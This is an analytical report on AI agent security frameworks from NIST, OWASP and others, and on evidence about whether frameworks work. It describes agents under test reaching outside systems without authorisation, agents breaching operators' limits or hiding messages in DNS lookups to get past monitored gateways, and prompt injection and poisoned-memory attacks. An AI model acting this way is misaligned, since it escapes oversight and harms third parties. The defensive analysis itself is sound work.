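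Some agents also keep notes from one task for use in later ones. Access control can restrict who writes to that memory, but it can't ensure that what an authorised writer saves is true. Suppose an attacker emails a company's agent to say that a supplier has a new bank account, and the agent saves the number. A month later, the agent pays an invoice into the attacker's account. Deleting the email after the number was saved wouldn't have prevented this, and the log for the day of the payment shows a routine transaction. To trace the fraud, the company would need a record of where each note came from.

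False information can also spread beyond one agent's memory. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told NIST that agents may cite poisoned sources and feed them into new knowledge systems, reinforcing the original manipulation.

Chains of agents make logging harder, because it works best when there is one step between a person and an action. If the company's agent asks a haulier's agent to arrange a delivery, and that agent asks a customs agent for a form, the customs system may record only the haulier's agent. Permissions should also shrink at each step, since the customs agent needs to know about only one shipment. If an agent passes on its own credentials, the next agent can do everything they allow. Engineers are working on a specification called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original authorisation along the chain and narrow it on the way. WorkOS, a company that sells login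 software, reports that NIST treats delegation over several steps as an open question.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation requested information on securing AI agents. In February, the centre opened the AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote agents that are secure and can work with one another (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). According to Paktiti's *Everything you should know about NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, its three parts are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity.

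On 5 February, another part of NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how companies can apply identity standards to agents. They asked how agents differ from other software and which standards would need adapting.

The candidate standards include OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE, which gives programs their own identities. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project doesn't cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may.

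In August, NIST responded to the replies with a post listing bad habits, including shared passwords, access keys that last for months and overly broad permissions. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten tenets for a good system. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should step in when the stakes rise. The system should record the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't alter.

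The tenets also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it tries to do. As with the discount list, a program outside the model controls what the agent can access. That program uses the delegation record to determine that the agent is answering an outsider.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans to publish a practice guide with examples built from commercial products. The guide will probably help engineers more than the tenets do. NIST's control overlays for agents haven't reached the draft stage.

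### OWASP's three documents

OWASP moved earlier, publishing its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list has entries for poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, abuse of identity and privileges, and rogue agents. It names most of the problems above, including some that OWASP's list for language model applications covers only indirectly. Both lists are guidance and contain no requirements.

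In June 2026 OWASP introduced a framework for deciding whether a company is ready for the AI agents it uses. *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (Poireault, 2026) describes its two scales. One has six levels of adoption, from tools that staff use without permission, through assistants built into a vendor's product, to agents that run code and agents the company builds itself. The other has four levels of governance, from no policy to continuous monitoring with automatic enforcement.

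A company places each agent on both scales and checks a table to see whether they match. Suppose an agent can write and run code on employees' laptops, but the company has only a general AI policy and an occasional security test. The company can improve its controls or take away the agent's permissions until the existing controls are sufficient. Taking away permissions is useful to a small firm because it costs little and can be done the same day.

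The adoption scale is a rough guide to danger. An agent's level depends partly on who built it, so a vendor's assistant with access to payroll may rank below an in-house agent that books meeting rooms. Systems of several agents also fit the scale awkwardly. Poireault writes that it extends to them, but the highest of its six levels is a custom in-house agent.

OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The document covers enforcement while an agent is running, an area that was less developed in OWASP's earlier guidance on agents. It isn't a formal standard, despite its name.

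### The document on rogue agents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA (the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, where "super intelligence" again means AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. In December, Parnes criticised the document in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026).

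The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The definition therefore covers an agent that breaks into a server to finish its task, but not one that does so because of an injected instruction.

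The ten practices run from preparation to public reporting. One measure under the first practice is to limit an agent's network access, with a strict allowlist where possible, and to route any access it needs through a monitored gateway. An allowlist names the addresses the agent may contact, and the network refuses all others. For an agent that has to repair a program during a test, the measure could work like this:

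1. The testers decide which outside addresses the task requires. The agent may need one site that supplies software packages and nothing else.
2. They close every other route out of the agent's machine, so that all traffic has to pass through the gateway. This includes the lookups that turn website names into numerical addresses, because an agent could hide a message in a name it looks up.
3. The gateway compares each request with the list. It forwards the requests that match, refuses the others and records both.
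4. A refused request alerts a person or stops the run, since the agent may be looking for a way out.
5. Before the real test, people try to get past the gateway. Other AI systems can try too, provided that a mistake couldn't harm a critical system.

The gateway can block a connection without determining its cause, so it can stop connections that result from either an injected instruction or the agent's own misguided shortcut. An assessor can test the gateway by replacing the model with a short program, as with the rule on outgoing email.

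Limiting an agent to a short list of approved sites has weaknesses. If a package site on the list accepts uploads from anyone, the agent could use it to publish something harmful. An agent whose job is to search the web can't work from a short list. One mistyped rule can also remove the restriction, which is why NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently.

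### Did the guidance cover the failures of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems without authorisation. Ordinary security guidance already covered the most obvious defences. The network measure above, for example, refers to an outcome in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework on unauthorised network access and use. Applying such guidance strictly to test environments would have made these failures much less likely.

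The AI security frameworks were less help because most of them assume an attacker. NIST's attack taxonomy leaves out failures without an adversary, but an agent could go too far without being attacked. OWASP had listed rogue agents as a risk in December 2025, but an entry on a risk list doesn't specify when a laboratory should stop a training run or whom it should call. NIST was still at an early stage in May 2026, when Raunak and Cihon (2026), in workshop slides titled *AI Incident Management*, described their task as "sketching the problem space".

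The October practices do directly address how to respond after such a failure. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the recommended steps. Operators should stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and revoke any credentials the agents obtained. They should also preserve the model, its logs and records of the actions the system refused. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

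The advice on evidence matters because an AI system can behave differently when investigators repeat the same conditions, a problem that ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* also notes. Investigators may need that evidence even to classify the incident, because at first they may not know whether an agent acted on its own or on a hidden instruction. The two may call for different investigations even if the damage looks the same, according to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review.

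The distinction hardly matters to a company whose server an agent enters, because the company has suffered an ordinary break-in. Parnes, who co-founded a security company, argues that the practices leave such victims exposed, which is partly fair. Under the practices, operators should notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, including third parties that weren't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts. But a victim has to rely on the operator to notice the incident and follow voluntary advice. The practices do little to help an outside company recognise an agent or keep it out, because they are mainly for operators.

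Incident reporting is another weak point. The practices encourage operators to share incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA after meeting their legal duties. *Eurasia Review* proposes a common international record, so that a laboratory in one country could learn from a near miss in another.

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. Participants warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to several connected services. Responders may have to cut off its permissions everywhere,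 which they can do only if they know what those permissions are.

| Date | Document or project | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Published guidance |
| January 2026 | NIST's request for information on agent security | Consultation |
| February 2026 | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Continuing programme |
| February 2026 | NIST's concept paper on agent identity | Comments closed in April; practice guide planned |
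| March 2026 | CoSAI's paper on agent identity | Version 1.0 |
| June 2026 | OWASP's maturity framework | Published guidance |
| August 2026 | NIST's post on bad identity habits | Published; informs the planned guide |
| September 2026 | Agent Control Standard | Donated to OWASP |
| October 2026 | Key Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Version 1.0, voluntary |
| October 2026 | NIST's ten tenets for agent identity | Published; current standards don't fully meet them |
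| November 2026 | NIST's report on the incident workshop | Published; revision of SP 800-61 planned |

### New standards or better use of the old ones?

NIST received about 650 replies to its concept paper, and respondents disagreed over whether standards for agents should be evolutionary or revolutionary. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said at a conference that more of them favoured the evolutionary approach. That is weak evidence that the approach is right, since many respondents probably build or run the existing systems.

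The case for existing standards is that the common failures, such as shared passwords and access keys left in unprotected files, are much older than agents. Companies can already use OAuth and SPIFFE as a starting point for issuing agents credentials that expire within minutes and work with only one service. A further protocol requires the sender to prove it is the credential's rightful holder, which makes a stolen credential useless to most thieves. According to the SC Media piece, many organisations are waiting for a NIST document they can turn into a checklist when they could be doing the basics.

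The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, tried to extend its existing list of identity risks to AI agents but found that it needed a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. No standard process exists for issuing credentials to agents. They may exist for only seconds, and anyone can copy them in large numbers.

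But a separate list of risks doesn't necessarily require separate controls. One of Kantara's risks is that an agent's identity still exists after the company retires the agent. The same thing happens with ordinary software accounts, and the remedy is to close the account. Another risk, "identity drift", is a better reason to add a new control, because an agent's capabilities can change while its permissions stay the same. A company that reviews permissions only when somebody changes jobs would miss this, so it should also review them when the supplier updates the model.

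One reader who commented on NIST's August post objected that the work can drift from what the person intended even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. Another said that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

An existing extension of OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests offers a partial answer. An agent could receive permission to pay £400 to one named supplier, rather than a general permission to make payments. The bank's system can then refuse anything else without judging the agent's intentions. This works well when somebody can describe the transaction beforehand, but badly for a request such as "find out why sales fell in March", because nobody knows in advance which files the agent will need.

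For a company's own agents on well-defined tasks, the evolutionary camp therefore has the better argument. New standards look more necessary when agents from different organisations work together. One commenter, whose company sells an alternative, noted that anyone who relies on an agent also relies on the people, keys and systems behind it, and that these dependencies add up along a chain. A company can inspect its own keys and systems, but it has few ways to check those behind an unknown party's agent, even if that agent has valid credentials. NIST has left untrusted outside agents for a possible later stage.

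## Does following a framework make AI systems more secure?

A framework can miss important threats, lead users to different verdicts on the same system, or fail to reduce breaches even when applied correctly. Researchers have audited the contents of some AI frameworks, but most of the evidence on whether users agree and whether breaches fall comes from ordinary cybersecurity. The evidence on breaches is weaker than its promoters claim.

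### Do frameworks cover the relevant threats?

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) audits three documents that many organisations use as guides to AI security: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. NIST's framework is about governance, the ICO's toolkit is about data protection, and ALTAI is an ethics checklist, so none of them is a security standard. The study acknowledges this and directs its criticism at organisations that rely on them for security.

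Five researchers read the documents line by line between May 2023 and May 2024. They noted every "security concern", meaning a recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written. Four industry experts then checked a sample, weighted towards the most serious concerns, and a concern was kept if at least three experts accepted it. The researchers multiplied each concern's probability (1 to 5) by its severity (1 to 4) to get a risk score.

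They found 136 concerns. The ICO's toolkit, for example, suggests that organisations map where their data goes but doesn't require it. NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them.

The study's best-known metric, the "compliance-security gap", is calculated as the share of concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high, although they present it as the share of risks a framework leaves unaddressed. A document whose only flaw was serious would score 100%, higher than the 50% for a document with a hundred flaws, half of them serious.

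The published gaps also don't match the ratings listed elsewhere in the study.

| Framework | Concerns | High or extremely high | Published gap | Gap calculated from the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 49 | 69% | 63% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 80% | 63% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 75% | 61% |

The three frameworks score almost the same on the study's own ratings. The discussion section gives yet another figure for NIST's gap, 56%, and a summary table swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI.

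Two other metrics have little to do with security. The study sorts concerns by root cause, such as ambiguous wording or a poorly defined process, and gives each cause a score equal to its share of the total risk. It reports an average score of 0.33 for ALTAI and 0.25 for the others, and treats the higher average as a bad sign. But the shares always add up to 1, so the average depends only on the number of causes, which was three for ALTAI and four for the others.

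ALTAI scores 0.51 on an "attack vector" index, far above NIST's 0.29 and the ICO's 0.30. Squaring each cause's share of the concerns and adding the squares reproduces all three figures, so the index measures how concentrated the concerns are in a few causes. ALTAI scores high because 19 of its 28 concerns are about poorly defined processes.

The average risk scores are more meaningful and are close together, at 10.5 out of 20 for NIST, 10.1 for the ICO and 9.2 for ALTAI.

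The audit shows that the three documents contain many vague passages, and the researchers agreed closely on which ones. But it is weak evidence about attacks. For example, it illustrates ALTAI's poorly defined processes with the algorithm that predicted British students' exam grades in 2020, which caused a scandal even though nobody attacked it.

A better test of coverage would start from a list of attacks, such as NIST's taxonomy, and check whether each framework has a useful control for every attack on it. The earlier email assistant example did this for a single attack, and all four control documents offered something relevant. A full test would also need to cover harder cases, such as an altered road sign, where restricting permissions doesn't help.

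### Do users reach the same judgement?

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for the severity of software flaws, has a longer record of such tests than the AI frameworks. An assessor answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Companies use the scores to help decide which flaws to fix first.

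In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to assess four flaws each. One flaw lets an attacker save a malicious script on a web page, and the script runs when somebody opens the page. Participants had to decide whether this attack requires a user to do anything. The answer in the official examples is yes, because the victim has to visit the page, but only 58% of participants gave that answer.

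Participants also judged whether a flaw lets the attacker affect anything beyond the vulnerable component. They split roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws for which the team analysed the answers. One wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

Individual participants were also inconsistent over time. When 59 of them reassessed two of the same flaws nine months later, 68% changed at least one severity rating, for example from medium to high. In total, 51 of the 118 ratings changed.

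These figures probably exaggerate the everyday problem, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose flaws and questions that experienced users had found troublesome. Two of the four flaws in the repeat test were also minor, and some participants thought they shouldn't get a score at all. Still, the main flaws were of very common types, and years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% had never read it. Most participants still found CVSS useful, partly because it helps them explain severity to customers.

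*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) aims to make AI risk assessment depend less on the assessor's judgement. The assessor inspects evidence, such as a project's list of software components or the log of an automated build, and scores each control from 0 to 3 by a written rubric. A program then uses MITRE ATLAS to work out how feasible each attack technique is. The program always gives the same result for the same scores, so assessors can disagree only about the scores.

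A written rubric should reduce that disagreement but can't remove it. Even a one-level difference can matter if it separates a control that works from one that exists mainly as documentation.

People can disagree about which requirements apply before they score anything. *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026) describes helping a large European manufacturer align with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential and important organisations. The researchers had to decide which passages called for action by the company, and they describe subjectivity as one of the main challenges of that step. Some passages only advise governments to promote a practice, but a government could later make it compulsory. Another team could reasonably have left those passages out and produced a shorter list of measures.

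### Attack tests on AI systems

A framework could have good coverage and consistent users without preventing any breaches. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) come closer to measuring results with an experiment in *STRIDE-AI*, which tests a method that combines NIST's framework, ATLAS and OWASP's list for language model applications. They applied the method to a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails.

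They tried 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. They then removed markup from the documents the chatbot retrieved and put tags around the text so that the model would treat it as data. The success rate fell to 15%.

The drop is large, but it is weak evidence for the framework because there was no comparison team, and a competent developer might have added the same tags without the framework. David C also distrusts defences like these tags because the model doesn't enforce them. Direct jailbreaks fell from 70% to 10%, although both measures concern retrieved documents, which a direct jailbreak doesn't need. An attacker with ten independent tries at a 15% success rate would still have about an 80% chance of getting through at least once.

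Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that they have only one case, in a sandbox, and that their risk scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement. They plan a study with several assessors.

Huang and colleagues also report improvements, but in calculated scores. When they set selected controls to the highest level, a summary measure of attack feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184 for KServe, an open-source project. Nobody tested this result by attacking KServe. Under the method's rules, stronger controls never make an attack look more feasible, so a lower score was expected. The team say the method doesn't predict how often incidents will happen.

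### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

Ordinary cybersecurity has more data on outcomes, notably from Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that the UK government launched in 2014. It requires five basic controls, including keeping software up to date and limiting access to accounts. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that the designers had in mind internet attacks that use publicly known tools. They considered many more controls but recognised that each one would make the scheme harder and more expensive to follow.

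Organisations with Cyber Essentials certification are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without it, according to the NCSC, which got the figure from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. The UK government cites the figure as proof that the scheme improves security, both in a minister's speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, and in a later press release.

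Comparing certified organisations with uncertified ones doesn't prove that certification improves security, because organisations choose whether to get certified. In early 2024, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1%, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Those organisations probably cared more about security than the rest before they applied.

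Suppose certification has no effect, and that each year one careful firm in 200 makes an insurance claim, compared with one careless firm in 20. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, certified firms will make 77% fewer claims per firm. Anyone who saw only the claims would think certification had worked very well.

Carefulness alone can't easily explain the whole 92%, though. Even if every certified firm in this example were careful and every other firm careless, the difference would be only 90%. To reach 92%, careful firms would have to be at least 12.5 times less likely to make a claim than careless ones, which seems like a lot.

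Differences in the insurance could explain some of the rest. A firm that received a policy free with its certificate may forget it has one, while a firm that paid for a policy is more likely to use it. Claims also leave out breaches that nobody notices or that cost too little to claim for. The certificate probably does prevent some breaches, since attackers often get in through out-of-date software and loose access, but we can't tell how many from the 92%.

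The minister also said in the speech that organisations which require their suppliers to get certified have fewer third-party incidents. The same doubt applies, because a company that checks its suppliers' certificates probably checks other things about them too.

The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*, an impact evaluation from 2024, finds that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes. Part of its evidence is survey opinion. According to *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), a summary by the certification company CyberSmart, 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. People who have paid for certification may well be right, but they can't compare their own company's costs with and without it.

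Even a proven security benefit would only partly carry over to AI. The five controls could stop an intruder from copying a model file from an out-of-date server, but they wouldn't stop an attack that hides an instruction in an email the company's assistant is supposed to read.

### What the SANS survey asked

Surveys of practitioners are another common source of claims about outcomes. In its announcement of MOSAIC, the project to coordinate AI security frameworks, SANS Institute says 60% of organisations lack the skills to defend against current threats and 27% report breaches directly linked to those gaps. It uses these figures to argue that fragmented guidance leads to "real incidents".

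The figures come from a survey of 947 people, 56% of them in North America, according to SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026). Most respondents were security leaders, and 16% worked in recruitment or human resources. SANS sells security training, and its partner in the survey, GIAC, sells certificates, so both benefit if employers worry about skills.

The 60% had to choose whether their bigger problem was "not having the right staff" or "not enough staff", and they chose the first. Even someone with an excellent team and no vacancies had to pick one. A separate question better indicates the size of the skills gap. SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) reports that 19% had no gap, 33% had a minor one, 35% a moderate one and 13% an extreme one.

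The 27% is the share of respondents who ticked "experienced breach" on a list of effects of skills gaps, where they could tick more than one. Nobody checked whether the breaches happened or whether better skills would have prevented them. SANS also leaves "unsure" answers out of its percentages unless it notes otherwise, which would raise the figure if many people didn't know what had caused a breach. The chart's title refers to effects "within the cybersecurity industry", so some respondents may not have had their own organisation in mind.

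Other surveys produce very different numbers. In a 2026 survey by the security company Fortinet, 86% of organisations reported at least one breach in the past year, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Report Reveals Stall in Cybersecurity Hiring*. The UK government says half of small businesses suffered a breach or attack in twelve months. The surveys used different questions and respondents, so their results don't contradict each other, but a reader could pick whichever figure suits an argument.

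None of this evidence links skills gaps to fragmented guidance. When SANS asked for the main obstacle to closing the gap, 36% of respondents named budgets and 21% named lack of time. A single agreed AI framework might save some of that time, but the survey didn't test this. The survey also covers cybersecurity in general, so the reported breaches may not have involved AI.

### Compliance without security

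The main objection to frameworks is that companies will aim to get certified rather than to be secure. A team with a fixed budget may spend its time collecting evidence for an auditor instead of fixing a dangerous flaw that no requirement covers. Managers may then turn down a request for more testing because they have the certificate. A company can pass an audit and still be insecure. The supermarket chain Hannaford lost millions of card numbers despite passing its payment card audit.

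A framework's requirements may be poor. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* cites a 2020 study by Stevens and colleagues that found 148 problems of varying severity in three digital security standards. Some requirements were too vague, and the standards included too little about responding quickly to threats. A company could follow such a standard exactly and still have the resulting weaknesses.

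Companies can also adopt a framework without putting it into practice. In the SANS survey, 54% of respondents said their organisation had a policy on AI security and governance, but only 38% said their organisation gave comprehensive AI security training, either to all staff or just to the security team.

These are good reasons not to treat a certificate as the goal, but they apply mostly to companies that would otherwise use the time better. A bank with a large security team has probably already restricted what its email assistant can open, so a framework may add little except paperwork. A small firm may have given its assistant access to the owner's whole mailbox without thinking about it. For that firm, one line about least privilege could prevent a serious leak, even if nobody reads the rest of the document.

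So a baseline should help the least prepared organisations most, provided they use it. But after almost ten years of Cyber Essentials, fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate, and the careless ones were presumably the least likely to apply. Pressure from customers may persuade organisations that ignore advice. Barclays, Lloyds, Santander UK and other banks have joined the NCSC in promoting the scheme to companies in critical supply chains.

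The baseline also has to be short. A firm with no security staff might manage five controls, but it is unlikely to work through the 243 control objectives in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix. For AI, the short list could consist mostly of the controls around the model that the main frameworks already share. Large companies would need more, and they should still have to do testing even if they hold a certificate for the short list.

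### A study that could settle the matter

Researchers could run an experiment to test whether such a baseline works. Suppose 200 firms of similar size use similar email assistants, and all agree to adopt the same short framework. Researchers randomly pick 100 firms to start now, and the rest start in a year. Because the order is random, careful firms should be about equally common in both groups.

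Outside testers attack every assistant at the start and again just before the second group begins. Each system contains a planted document with no real secrets, and an attack succeeds if the testers extract it. They should design their attacks for each system instead of using a fixed list. They shouldn't know which firms have adopted the framework, although they may guess from the defences they meet.

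If testers could get the document out of 60% of the systems without the framework and 40% of those with it, a study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a drop in real breaches from 4% of firms a year to 2% with the same reliability would take far more firms, about 1,140 in each group. That is a good reason to use attack tests as the main measure and record real incidents alongside them.

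The analysis should count every firm in the group it was assigned to, including firms that gave up or only filled in the forms. Excluding those firms would bring back the problem with the insurance figures, because the firms that finished would probably be the more careful ones. It would also hide one of the main ways a framework can fail, which is that firms don't fully carry it out.

A third group of firms could help show whether the framework itself makes a difference. These firms would get the same money and staff time for security as the first group, but no framework. If they did just as well in the attack tests, the benefit would have come from the extra resources, and the choice of framework would hardly matter. The difference between these two groups would probably be smaller than the difference between the first group and firms that did nothing, so the researchers would have to recruit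 more firms to detect it.

Testers who find a dangerous flaw in a firm that is still waiting can't ethically leave it open for months, but telling the firm makes it more secure and shrinks the difference between the groups. The researchers could report such flaws at once and count only the first attack in each round.

A large customer could run a cheaper trial without randomly assigning suppliers. A bank, for example, could require each supplier to adopt an AI security baseline when its contract comes up for renewal. Suppliers whose contracts end in January probably differ little from those whose contracts end in December, so testers could compare the security of the two groups in the months between. The bank would have to keep to the renewal dates, because if suppliers could volunteer to go first, the early group would contain more of the careful ones.
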